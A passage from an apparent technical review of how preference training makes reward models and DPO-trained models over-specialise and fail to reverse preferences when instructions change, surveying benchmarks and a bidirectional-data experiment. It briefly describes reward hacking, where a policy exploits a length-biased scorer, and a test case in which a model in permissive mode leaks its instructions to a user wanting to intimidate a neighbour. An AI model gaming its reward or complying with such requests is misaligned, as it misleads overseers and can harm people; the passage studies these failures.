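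The results for a smaller Llama model show that the reward model did use the problem when it was there. Having the reward model pick from eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8 to 35.2 per cent when it was given the correct problem, and to 32.2 per cent when it was given no problem. When it was given a different problem, accuracy fell to 24.0 per cent, slightly below the 24.8 per cent without picking. Deleting the problem may have lowered accuracy so little because a solution often repeats enough of the problem to be judged alone. These reward models learned from labels of right and wrong instead of preference pairs, and Xu and colleagues replaced the whole problem instead of an instruction about format. Still, a model that can score responses without the prompt doesn't necessarily ignore the prompt when it is there.

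### When learning carries over to the opposite instruction

The premise about shared parameters needs more support than the fact that they are shared, because learning can carry over in helpful or harmful ways. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive how a training step on one pair changes the scores of other prompts and responses. For an explicit reward model, they assume that training changes only the final layer, which turns the hidden representation h into a score. The network computes h, a list of numbers, from the prompt and response together.

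Applied to a crossed pair, their formula says that a training step under instruction a changes the two gaps by

change in d_a = k (v_a · v_a)

change in d_b = k (v_a · v_b).

Here v_a is the representation of A minus the representation of B under instruction a, and v_b is the same difference under instruction b. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The positive number k is the learning rate times 1 − σ(d_a), which shrinks as the margin grows.

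The outcome depends on how v_a and v_b are related:

- If they are the same, both gaps rise equally and only c grows. This would happen if the representation recorded the number of bullet points but not whether the number was right.
- If they are at right angles, d_b doesn't change, so c and t grow equally.
- If they are exact opposites, d_b falls as d_a rises and only t grows. This would happen if the representation recorded whether a response met the instruction. The model would then learn to prefer B under "exactly three" without ever training on a reversed pair.

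So one-sided training can still improve switching even if all four premises are true. InstructGPT's success with kinds of instruction that were rare in its training data fits that possibility. But Wang and colleagues measured low reversed-side accuracy after one-sided training, which fits the possibility that it harms switching.

The formula also shows that a large margin has no special effect in this simplified model. Both changes contain the same factor k, so for a single crossed pair, each unit added to the margin under a changes d_b by the same amount, whether the margin rises from 0 to 1 or from 9 to 10. A larger margin means only that more updates have accumulated, and those updates may or may not be harmful.

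### Failures that look similar

Reward hacking, in which a policy learns to produce responses that its scorer overrates, can happen while the instruction stays the same. Over-specialisation can appear in the scores of two fixed responses before any policy uses those scores. But over-specialisation can lead to reward hacking. If the common part of a reward model's scores strongly favours long answers, a policy can earn high scores by writing at length even when users ask for brevity.

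Likelihood displacement concerns the probability of the chosen response, not its rank. A model may become less likely to write either A or B and still rank them correctly under both instructions. It may also become more likely to write A under both instructions, which would be over-specialisation without displacement.

Forgetting means losing an ability the model had before training. On a crossed pair, it would appear as a fall in t. In run 1 of the invented example, t rose, so the model forgot nothing about bullet counts. Subtracting c from both of that run's gaps would restore the right order on every pair. If t had fallen to zero, the same correction would leave nothing to rank the responses by. A real training run may cause both problems, so telling them apart requires measuring c and t before and after training.

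### Prompt-free and prompt-related rewards

Few datasets contain crossed pairs, so measuring c and t usually requires new data. Mao and colleagues developed a related split that works on existing preference datasets. They first took pairs from two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, an explicit reward model. They compared the model's score gap for each pair under its own prompt with the gap under randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset. The gaps under the random prompts centred on the original values.

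This suggests that most of the gap came from the responses alone. It doesn't show that the model would fail on crossed pairs, because a random prompt rarely reverses which response is better, and a well-written response might rightly score higher under many prompts.

Mao and colleagues divide a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which is whatever remains. For two responses, the gap under prompt x is then

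Δ(x) = Δ_related(x) + Δ_free.

Many splits satisfy this equation, so the researchers use information theory to choose one. They treat each preference as the toss of a biased coin, with σ(gap) as the chance of heads. The prompt-related coin must share no information with the model's average preference across prompts, and the prompt-free coin must carry no information about the prompt. These conditions still allow a useless solution in which one part is infinitely positive and the other infinitely negative, so that both coins always land the same way. To rule it out, they also make the prompt-related coin as unpredictable as possible.

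They prove that the best split satisfies, for each pair of responses,

average over prompts of σ( Δ(x) − Δ_free ) = 1/2.

Once the prompt-free gap is removed, the model prefers neither response on average. The left side falls steadily as Δ_free rises, so a binary search can find the value of Δ_free by repeatedly halving a range that contains it. The search needs no additional reward model.

If a and b are the only prompts and have equal weight, the prompt-free gap is exactly c. Subtracting c leaves gaps of t and −t, and σ(t) and σ(−t) always average to 1/2. With more prompts or unequal weights, the two splits can give very different answers.

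One reason is that Mao and colleagues average preferences, not scores. In their example, one response leads by a million points on 0.1 per cent of prompts and trails by one point on all the others. Averaging the scores would put that response about 1,000 points ahead, but their equation gives a prompt-free gap of about −1. Because c and t are plain averages, one extreme gap could dominate them in the same way, so both sides of each crossed pair are worth checking as well as the averages.

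The choice of prompts also matters. A crossed pair keeps the request fixed and uses two instructions chosen to reverse the preference. Mao and colleagues instead sample whole prompts and weight each by how likely it was to produce the two responses. When they cannot compute that likelihood, they give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight among the other prompts.

That weight can change the conclusion. Suppose a model handles a crossed pair perfectly, with gaps of 4 and −4, so c is 0 and t is 4. If p is 0.9 and b is the only other prompt, the equation gives a prompt-free gap of about 3.8, even though the model reverses its preference when the instruction changes. If p is 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this estimate pessimistic, since it counts any preference that hasn't been tested with other prompts as possibly spurious.

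They name as their main limitation the assumption that the two parts add up to the total reward. A reward model might instead multiply a score for relevance by a score for length. Because the assumption may not hold, they don't use the prompt-related part as a reward by itself. In a simulation with multiplied scores, their method still gave most pairs with a shorter chosen response a lower prompt-free gap, as it should when a model is biased towards longer responses. The formulas for c and t don't depend on this assumption, because any two gaps have a half-sum and a half-difference.

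### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs a reward model should train on next. At each step, their algorithm draws random pairs and computes this gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs with a gap below a threshold go into the training batch. The others return to the dataset and may be drawn again later, up to a set number of times. The algorithm sorts the gaps into a low and a high cluster and sets the threshold to a moving average of the boundary between them.

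A strongly negative prompt-free gap means the model tends to prefer the rejected response whatever the prompt. Training on that pair helps, whether it reduces this bias or strengthens the prompt-related part. When the gap is large and positive, the model may already rank the pair correctly for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training could reinforce them.

The researchers tested the method on two artificial datasets made from SHP, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one, the chosen response was longer in 80 per cent of pairs. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly on those pairs and fell on the others, as we would expect if the model was learning to reward length. With prioritised training, most of the gap was prompt-related, and average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6 to 55.8 per cent. Both models still scored only about 30 per cent on the benchmark's hard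 chat questions, well below chance.

The other dataset contained crossed pairs. For half of the original examples, the researchers added a copy with the labels reversed and a new instruction in the prompt. The instruction asked for a response "as short as possible" if the originally chosen response was the longer one, and for a response as long as possible otherwise.

Ordinary training on this mixture unexpectedly gave the model a strong prompt-free preference for the responses that had originally been rejected. Mao and colleagues explain that the added examples were easier to learn because length alone determined which response was preferred, whereas the original preferences depended on subtler qualities. Crossed pairs therefore don't guarantee a balanced model, because c can grow in favour of one side if that side is much easier to learn.

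Average accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4 per cent after ordinary training on the mixture, 51.6 per cent after prioritised training, and 52.0 per cent after ordinary training on original examples alone. So prioritising recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Part of the recovery may have come from training less on the added pairs, since the method favoured the original ones. The RewardBench scores can't show whether this happened, because the benchmark doesn't test whether the model still prefers the shorter answer when a prompt asks for one. The researchers' plots are more encouraging, because the gaps for both kinds of pair are mainly prompt-related.

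The method also worked on ordinary datasets. The table compares it with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data. The RewardBench results come from reward models trained on 300,000 pairs. For the other tests, a reward model trained on SHP either picked the best of 32 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct or chose the pairs for training Llama with DPO. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10. All results are averages over three runs.

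| Test | Standard training | RRM | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench, Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| MT-Bench, second turn, DPO | 6.51 | 7.46 | 8.03 |

The gains over standard training are large compared with the variation between runs, but the lead over RRM on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO is only about the size of that variation. The method changes which pairs the model trains on and encourages large prompt-related gaps, without capping the margin. Its success therefore supports the view that the source of a margin matters more than its size, but none of these tests compares scores for the same pair under opposite instructions.

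### Why implicit rewards may be more vulnerable

Mao and colleagues did not apply their split to DPO, because its implicit reward becomes unstable when the prompt and response don't match. Their results therefore concern explicit reward models. Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models directly. They trained both from the same language models with the same data and loss, so only the way of computing the score differed.

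In a controlled experiment, researchers trained four small language models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four responses expressing agreement were always chosen, and four expressing disagreement were always rejected. The researchers then tested the models on the original responses and on paraphrases of them.

| Responses in the test | Prompts | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
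|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Seen in training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit rewards ranked nearly all of the paraphrases backwards, whereas random ranking would have got about 50 per cent right. The formula for implicit rewards suggests why. An update on a chosen response tends to make other responses more likely if they use the same tokens in similar contexts. But it can make responses with different tokens less likely, even when they mean the same thing, particularly if those tokens were likely alternatives to the ones in the chosen response.

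In these data, agreement was also the preferred response under every prompt. Perfect accuracy on new prompts shows that the preference carried over, but a scorer that never read the statement could have done just as well.

The researchers repeated the comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on UltraFeedback and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of math solutions. They tested each set on similar data, on data with different wording or style, and on a different subject area. The margin here is the average size of the score gap, whether or not the order is right, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

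| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Similar | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
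| RewardMATH | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Explicit rewards did better with new wording, and much better after training on mathematics. But implicit rewards did better when models trained on UltraFeedback were tested on mathematics and code. In that case the explicit rewards had the larger margin but lower accuracy, which is another reason not to judge a scorer by its margin alone.

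Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards perform poorly because the same model must learn both to recognise good responses and to write them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified them with 99.3 per cent accuracy, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward. The model behind the implicit reward had learned to rank responses without learning to write them, since it never produced a correct cycle.

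The paraphrase results don't measure c and t, because that test rewords the responses, while a crossed pair keeps the same responses and changes what the user wants. But the reliance on tokens suggests a particular risk for DPO. Both sides of a crossed pair contain the same response tokens, so an update that favours A under one instruction may carry over strongly to the other. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li (2025) that, under simplifying conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the responses are the same as in training. This helps when the new prompt calls for the same preference, but it could make the model favour the wrong response when the prompt calls for the opposite one.

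## How to test whether scores and behaviour change with the instruction

Held-out pairs mostly favour the same kind of response as the training pairs, so a model's accuracy on them can rise even as it gets worse at following the opposite instruction. Suppose 95 of every 100 held-out pairs favour the usual kind of response and the other 5 favour the opposite kind. If training raises accuracy on the 95 from 90 to 98 per cent and lowers accuracy on the 5 from 80 to 20 per cent, overall accuracy still rises from 89.5 to 94.1 per cent.

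Adding instructions to the test prompts doesn't show whether a model follows them if the better response is obvious without them. Each of the 1,998 response pairs in Preference Bench comes with a written criterion for judging it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested several models on these pairs with and without the criteria. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, ranked 91.0 per cent of the pairs correctly with the criteria and 88.8 per cent without them. For Prometheus-2, a model trained to apply such criteria, the figures were 95.1 and 95.0 per cent. A high score with the criteria therefore doesn't show that a model is applying them.

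### Two test designs

One design tests the scorer on crossed pairs, which keep the two responses fixed and change the prompt. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything, and it gives the two score gaps needed to calculate the common part, c, and the instruction-dependent part, t.

If each side of a crossed pair is counted separately, a scorer that guesses and one that ignores the prompt both get about 50 per cent right. Counting a pair as correct only when both sides are right distinguishes them, because the guesser then gets 25 per cent of pairs right and the scorer that ignores the prompt gets none.

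A scorer test doesn't show what a model would write. The model might rarely produce either fixed response. If the scores are implicit rewards, it might still be more likely to produce the lower-scoring one.

The other design keeps the request fixed, changes the instruction and examines the model's outputs. This tests the behaviour that users see, but it requires choosing how to measure that behaviour. Outputs also vary between samples when the instruction stays the same, so some of the difference is noise. A failure can also have several causes, since a model that writes three bullet points when the user asked for two may favour three or may count badly.

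With either design, a developer needs results from before and after preference training to show that the training caused a failure. To tell whether the margin or the data was responsible, the developer also needs training runs that differ only in the margin or only in the data. Most published tests cover finished models, so they measure how well a scorer or model responds to the prompt, but not how training produced that result.

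### Similar questions with different answers

Contrast Instructions, an early test of scorers, uses pairs of similar questions that need different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built it from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They used a model that turns sentences into vectors to find similarly worded questions, and left out pairs so similar that they probably meant the same thing.

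Two measures test whether a reward model's scores change with the instruction, using pairs of questions that each have their own answer. Response consistency is how often the model, given one question, scores that question's answer above the other question's answer. Instruction consistency is how often the model scores an answer higher with its own question than with the other question. Reward models made from LLaMA-7B reached 53.6 per cent on the first measure and 49.4 per cent on the second, about what guessing would give. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, reached 82.8 and 81.7 per cent.

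Response consistency is a crossed-pair test, so 53.6 per cent is a clear failure. Instruction consistency is harder to interpret. Preference training doesn't fix the zero point of the scores for each prompt, so a reward model could rank every pair of responses correctly and still score an answer higher with the wrong question. The test also changes the request, so a low score may mean that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

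Shen and colleagues also studied whether a reward model's consistency affects the chatbot trained with it. They trained two chatbots on StackExchange questions, one with a standard reward model and one with a reward model trained on contrast examples. In a human evaluation on 500 questions, the second chatbot gave more useful answers. This suggests that tests of reward models are relevant to chatbot behaviour, though the evaluation didn't test whether the chatbot adapted to a changed instruction.

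### Instructions that oppose a strong preference

Pitis and colleagues built crossed pairs in which the request stays the same. Their Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets contain over 20,000 examples generated by GPT-4 Turbo. In one example, the user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers sales and supply chains. A criterion about nutritional facts and history favours the first, and a criterion about economic impact favours the second. Another version replaces each criterion with a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class, so the scorer has to infer the criterion. In small checks, people agreed with 97 per cent of the labels for criteria and 95 per cent for scenarios.

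UltraRM's accuracy on these pairs was 52.3 per cent without a criterion and 87.6 per cent with one. It fell to 77.3 per cent with scenarios, where the model had to work out the preference itself.

The results with criteria are less reassuring than they look, because neither pizza essay is better in general. The part of the score gap that doesn't depend on the instruction is therefore probably small, and even a modest instruction-dependent part can reverse the order. Pitis and colleagues also tried an instruction that opposes a strong preference. They took pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and added a note asking for bad examples, with poorer answers rated higher. A model that followed the note would usually pick the answer people had rejected.

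The table shows accuracy on RPR and agreement with people's original choices on Chatbot Arena. In the last column, lower is better.

| Model | RPR, no criterion | RPR, with criterion | Chatbot Arena, no note | Chatbot Arena, note asking for bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.1% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM | 51.0% | 86.7% | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 72.0% | 39.3% |
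| Mistral RM after training on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 77.2% | 51.8% |

The note barely affected UltraRM, whose reversed-side accuracy was only about 28 per cent. This is close to a worst case, because requests for bad answers are unusual and may be absent from a reward model's training data. But UltraRM did well on RPR, which shows that the result of a crossed-pair test depends heavily on how strong a preference the instruction has to overcome.

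The last row of the table shows the Mistral reward model after the researchers trained it further on about 34,000 examples from RPR and UltraFeedback. Its accuracy on new RPR pairs rose to 98.5 per cent, and its agreement with ordinary preferences on Chatbot Arena hardly changed. On Multifaceted Bench, a set of pairs made by other researchers, accuracy with context rose from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent. Training on reversed preferences therefore improved switching, as we would expect if one-sided data had caused the weakness. The experiment didn't vary the margin separately, so the margin may also matter.

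### Finding the relevant preference among many

A deployed model may have to pick out the relevant preference from a long description of the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 165,888 preference pairs. Its 288 user profiles combine 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences. The values come from the World Values Survey and cover subjects such as religion and immigration. The style preferences cover length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

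For each conversation, the researchers paired responses with opposite stances, opposite styles, or both. Different users prefer different responses, so a scorer with one fixed preference can't do well. The researchers tested four language models as judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two Skywork reward models, under 11 prompting settings.

The best model's accuracy rose from 42 per cent with no information about the user to about 75 per cent with the full profile, which contains around 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 per cent, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given those statements. But the result does mean that the pairs have clear answers, so the full profile is difficult because the model must find the relevant statements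 and weigh them correctly.

Sometimes one response matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the six models favoured the style match by 33 percentage points on average. They still favoured style when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the larger number of value statements doesn't explain the result. Neither response is clearly right given the user's wishes in these cases. But if models follow style preferences more readily than content preferences, a switching test that uses only length and tone may overstate how adaptable a model is.

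The profiles also let researchers measure what a scorer favours when it is given no information about the user. Ghate and colleagues found that five of the six models favoured longer responses, while Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured concise ones. An instruction to be brief would therefore have to overcome a preference for length in most of these models.

### Accuracy and consistency

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, made the choice harder by giving each request four acceptable responses. Language models wrote the responses to differ in how formal, concise, technical, objective and structured they were. Another model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, the best response to one prompt is a precise legal definition, and the best response to another is an explanation for teenagers at a community safety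 workshop. This test changes the whole prompt, including the purpose and audience, not only the instruction.

The benchmark has 1,097 such sets of responses. Each of the four prompts also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per set. The researchers tested 24 models on three measures:

- Pairwise accuracy is how often the scorer ranks the right response above one of the others.
- Best-of-four accuracy is how often it ranks the right response first.
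- Consistency is how often it ranks all four responses in the same order under a prompt and its two paraphrases.

The first row of the table gives the results that a scorer would get by ignoring the prompt completely.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
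| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Two DPO-trained models | 54.5–55.4% | 29.9–31.1% | 55.9–58.8% |

Skywork had the best pairwise accuracy of the 24 models, and Qwen3-235B had the best accuracy at picking one response from four. Even these two failed to pick the right response about half the time.

High consistency is useful only alongside high accuracy, since a scorer can be perfectly consistent if its scores don't depend on the prompt. The DPO-trained models were about as consistent as Skywork but not much more accurate than chance, as we would expect if the common part made up most of each score gap. Zhou and Li also compared two models built on the same base, Tulu 3 8B. The explicit reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 62.7 per cent, against 55.4 per cent for the implicit rewards of the DPO model. This fits Razin and colleagues' evidence that implicit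 rewards can be more fragile, although the two Tulu models may differ in other ways besides how they compute scores.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. A prompt written to suit a response may reuse its wording, which would make the match easier to spot than in a real conversation. The researchers checked a random 20 per cent of the items by hand.

### Reversing the examples

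A developer can also convey a user's preferences through examples, by putting some of the user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. The model then has to infer what the user likes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models' predictions depend on the labels in these examples. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels without changing the responses, so that the examples described a user with the opposite tastes. The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that change after the swap.

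For reward models built from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, the average flip rate across three datasets was only 14.05 per cent. The models used the examples, but apparently not their labels. On one dataset, adding the examples raised the Qwen model's training accuracy from 48.4 to 97.1 per cent, but its accuracy on new pairs was 53.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before. Their method, which writes the labelled preferences into some of the model's weights, had a flip rate of 77.81 per cent.

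If we treat the original and swapped labels as two opposed instructions, an initially correct prediction flips only when t is greater than the absolute value of c. The flip rate is therefore the share of initially correct pairs for which the instruction-dependent part is larger in magnitude than the common part.

The flip rate should be read alongside accuracy, because a scorer that guessed at random would have a flip rate of about 50 per cent, far above 14.05 per cent, without having learned anything about the user. When accuracy on new pairs is only 53.3 per cent, many of the initially correct predictions are probably luck.

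### The ECLIPTICA benchmark

Among behaviour tests, ECLIPTICA holds the request fixed most strictly. Wanaskar and colleagues paired each of 300 short requests, 25 from each of 12 subject areas, with ten types of instruction, giving 3,000 test cases. For instance, the question "Should schools have dress codes?" appears once with each type of instruction, such as to be brief, to be formal or to present both sides.

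They derived the instructions from preference data in several steps:

1. They took 10,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons.
2. Five language models each proposed an instruction that would make the chosen response right and the rejected one wrong.
3. The researchers kept a case only if at least three of the five proposals had similar meanings, according to an automatic measure called BERTScore.
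4. They standardised the wording and grouped the instructions into ten types.
5. Two people rated the instructions for clarity, practicality and safety. An instruction stayed only if both gave it at least 4 out of 5.

This process links the instructions to real preferences, but no step checks that a different instruction would reverse the preference. Many of the ten types are compatible, since one answer can be brief, formal and cautious at once. ECLIPTICA therefore mainly tests whether a model's outputs differ in suitable ways, which is easier than reversing a preference.

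Some instructions also don't fit the request. A question about burnout among healthcare workers comes with an instruction to support artists who are concerned about AI, and a question about work-life balance comes with an instruction to follow copyright guidelines. These instructions seem to be left over from another subject, and a model that sensibly ignored them could lose marks.

The score for switching is

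fidelity × shift.

Shift is the distance in meaning between a model's answers to the same request under different instructions. Fidelity is how well an answer fits its instruction, which the paper defines in two ways. One is the similarity between the answer and a list of expected qualities, such as "brief" and "direct". The other is the probability that an automatic classifier matches the answer to the right instruction. These definitions may disagree, because an answer with one cautious sentence might be easy to classify as "safety first" without being especially cautious.

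Because the score is fidelity multiplied by shift, a model can't score well by giving the same answer every time, or by giving very different answers that don't fit the instructions. But a model that follows instructions well and changes its answers only a little (fidelity 0.8, shift 0.3) gets the same score, 0.24, as one that changes its answers a lot but often doesn't follow the instructions (fidelity 0.4, shift 0.6).

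The target score is 1, which would require answers that differ very greatly in meaning. Good answers to the same question should usually share most of their content, so a higher shift isn't always better. Wanaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score highly by changing its style a lot. Models that never saw the instructions still scored 0.20 to 0.24, so zero isn't a realistic floor. Models that did see them scored 0.37 to 0.39.

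### How a model can score well on the companion tests

Wanaskar and colleagues also added a pair of opposed instructions to each of three existing test sets. These pairs are closer to a true reversal than most of ECLIPTICA's instructions, but each test set's score leaves out something important.

| Test | Opposed instructions | Score | Poor behaviour that can score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Admit uncertainty; answer confidently | Difference in expressed uncertainty | Doubting known facts, then stating falsehoods with confidence |
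| Conditional Safety | Refuse anything potentially harmful; refuse only clear dangers | Difference in refusal rates | Giving harmful or useless answers in permissive mode |
| Length Control | At most 50 words; at least 200 words with examples | Ratio of average lengths | Writing 100 words and 500 words |

For TruthfulQA, a program looks for 23 phrases that express uncertainty. It doesn't check whether the answer is true or whether the model had reason to be unsure. A well-informed model that rarely needs to say "I don't know" would show little difference between the two instructions, which would lower its score.

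The safety test uses a similar list of 25 signs of refusal. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of requests under the strict instruction and 15 per cent under the permissive one. Its refusal gap is 0.80, whatever its answers under the permissive instruction contain. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to intimidate a neighbour. The DPO model refuses under the strict instruction, but under the permissive one it repeats part of its instructions to the user. A program that looks for refusals could count this as a successful switch.

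The gap is also an absolute value, so a model that refused more often under the permissive instruction would score as well as one that switched in the right direction. A model can reach the target of 1 only by answering every request in permissive mode, even though the permissive instruction requires it to refuse clearly dangerous ones.

Wanaskar and colleagues propose multiplying the refusal gap by one minus the rate of harmful answers in permissive mode. If 30 per cent of the permissive answers were harmful, a refusal gap of 0.80 would give a score of 0.56. This would penalise harmful answers but not incoherent or evasive ones.

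The length test is the easiest to fix. Its target is for the longer answer to be more than four times the length of the shorter one, so answers of 100 and 500 words would pass even though the shorter one is twice its 50-word limit. Counting how often a model meets both limits for the same request would directly test whether it follows the instructions, though not whether the short answer kept the most important information.

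### Counting unwanted changes

A model can also follow an instruction but change something the user wanted to keep. For example, it might shorten a formal letter as requested but make it chatty. Goal-space measures of steerability include such side effects. They score each text from 0 to 1 on several attributes, such as length, formality and reading difficulty, so each text is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute.

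Let s be the starting text, g the user's goal and o the model's output. The user wants the change g − s, and the model makes the change o − s. The share of the requested change that the model achieves is

p = (o − s) · (g − s) / ‖g − s‖²,

where the dot is again the sum of entry-by-entry products and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The side effect is the part of the model's change that doesn't lie in the requested direction:

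e = ‖(o − s) − p(g − s)‖.

A perfect result has p = 1 and e = 0. If p is below 1, the model has done too little, and if p is above 1, the model has overshot.

Suppose the letter starts with a length of 0.8 and a formality of 0.7. The user wants a length of 0.2 and the same formality, but the output has a length of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The model has made 83 per cent of the requested change in length, with a side effect of 0.3 on formality. A test of length alone would record a near success. The lost formality might even increase ECLIPTICA's shift, which counts any change in meaning or style that the automatic measure detects.

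To detect over-specialisation, a developer would need to test opposite requests. A model that had learned to favour long answers might have a p close to 1 when users ask for more detail and close to 0 when they ask for less. Averaging the two values would hide the problem, just as overall accuracy hides a failure on the reversed side of a crossed pair.

The results depend on which attributes the developer includes and how they are scaled. If factual accuracy isn't included, a model could introduce errors without increasing the measured side effect. Some side effects are reasonable. For example, a text rewritten for young children will usually become less formal as well as easier to read.

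## An experiment in which one-sided training raised the margin and lost the reversed preference

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether one-sided training weakens a model's response to changed instructions. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba, and tested both on crossed pairs. One version learned only from pairs on the usual side, which they call forward pairs. The other also learned from reversed pairs, which they made with a method called Bidirectional Preference Synthesis (BPS). BPS changes only the data, so both versions used the ordinary DPO loss, with β at 0.1.

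### Turning near misses into crossed pairs

The researchers took 2,000 prompts from the training set of IFBench, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. Qwen wrote three responses to each prompt. Of these 6,000 responses, 3,420 met some but not all of the prompt's constraints, and 2,428 of those met at least half. The researchers used these near misses to build both kinds of pair.

For each forward pair, a teacher model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote hints about which constraints the near miss had broken and what to change. Qwen then rewrote its own response using these hints. If the corrected response met every constraint, it became the chosen response and the near miss became the rejected one. This gave 1,443 forward pairs.

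A reversed pair needs a prompt under which the near miss is the better response. Gemini first summarised what each near miss had achieved, and ruled out any with factual errors, unsafe content or missing material. It then wrote a new prompt that the near miss satisfied. If the original prompt asked for two bullet points and the near miss had three, the new prompt had to ask for three, because dropping the limit would have made the correction acceptable too. The new prompt also could not quote the near miss or ask for a copy of it.

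In a separate check, the teacher accepted a reversed pair only if the near miss was truthful, complete and clearly better than the correction under the new prompt. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed. Adding them brought the full BPS training set to 1,725 pairs, with about one reversed pair for every five forward pairs.

Most near misses in the validated pairs broke rules about format or required words. About 4 per cent answered a different question. For example, one prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock, and Qwen named the largest country by area. The new prompt asked for the largest country by area, so here the request changed as well as the instruction.

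### Accuracy on the reversed side

The researchers compared the two versions after 100 training steps, on 146 crossed pairs that neither had trained on. They repeated the test on 151 crossed pairs for which a different model, Kimi-K2.6, had written and checked the new prompts. The margins are implicit rewards averaged over tokens, so they are much smaller than margins for whole responses.

| Source of test pairs | Training | Original-side margin | Original-side accuracy | Reversed-side margin | Reversed-side accuracy |
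|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Forward pairs only | 0.540 | 99.3% | −0.349 | 6.8% |
| Gemini | BPS | 0.292 | 100.0% | 0.011 | 62.3% |
| Kimi | Forward pairs only | 0.854 | 99.3% | −0.374 | 9.3% |
| Kimi | BPS | 0.663 | 99.3% | −0.005 | 61.6% |

On the Gemini pairs, the forward-only model ranked 145 of the 146 pairs correctly under the original prompt but only 10 under the new one. The BPS model ranked all 146 correctly under the original prompt and 91 under the new one. A developer who tested only the original prompt would have seen almost equal accuracy and a larger margin for the forward-only model.

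The result held when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. Average reversed-side accuracy was 8.0 per cent with forward pairs only and 65.5 per cent with BPS, and the gap remained large in every run.

Three human annotators also agreed with the reversed labels. Each judged 200 held-out crossed pairs, half from Gemini and half from Kimi, without knowing which response was the near miss. By majority vote, they preferred the near miss under the new prompt in 99 per cent of pairs. They found the prompt natural in 91 per cent and thought it gave away the response in 0.5 per cent. The Kimi pairs were weaker on other criteria, and 67 of the 100 passed every check, compared with 99 of the 100 Gemini pairs.

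The forward-only model did much worse where the new prompt changed the format than where it changed the question. Across 195 held-out pairs, it ranked 2.2 per cent of format cases correctly on the reversed side, 5.4 per cent of cases about required words, and 60 per cent of cases where the near miss had answered a different question. Although the last group had only ten pairs, the pattern makes sense if the model can match an answer to a new question but has learned to rank a format lower wherever it appears.

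*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers some independent support for this kind of carry-over. A training step on one preference pair had a negligible effect on unrelated responses, but during training on many pairs together, updates from one pair affected related responses in others.

### A smaller common part

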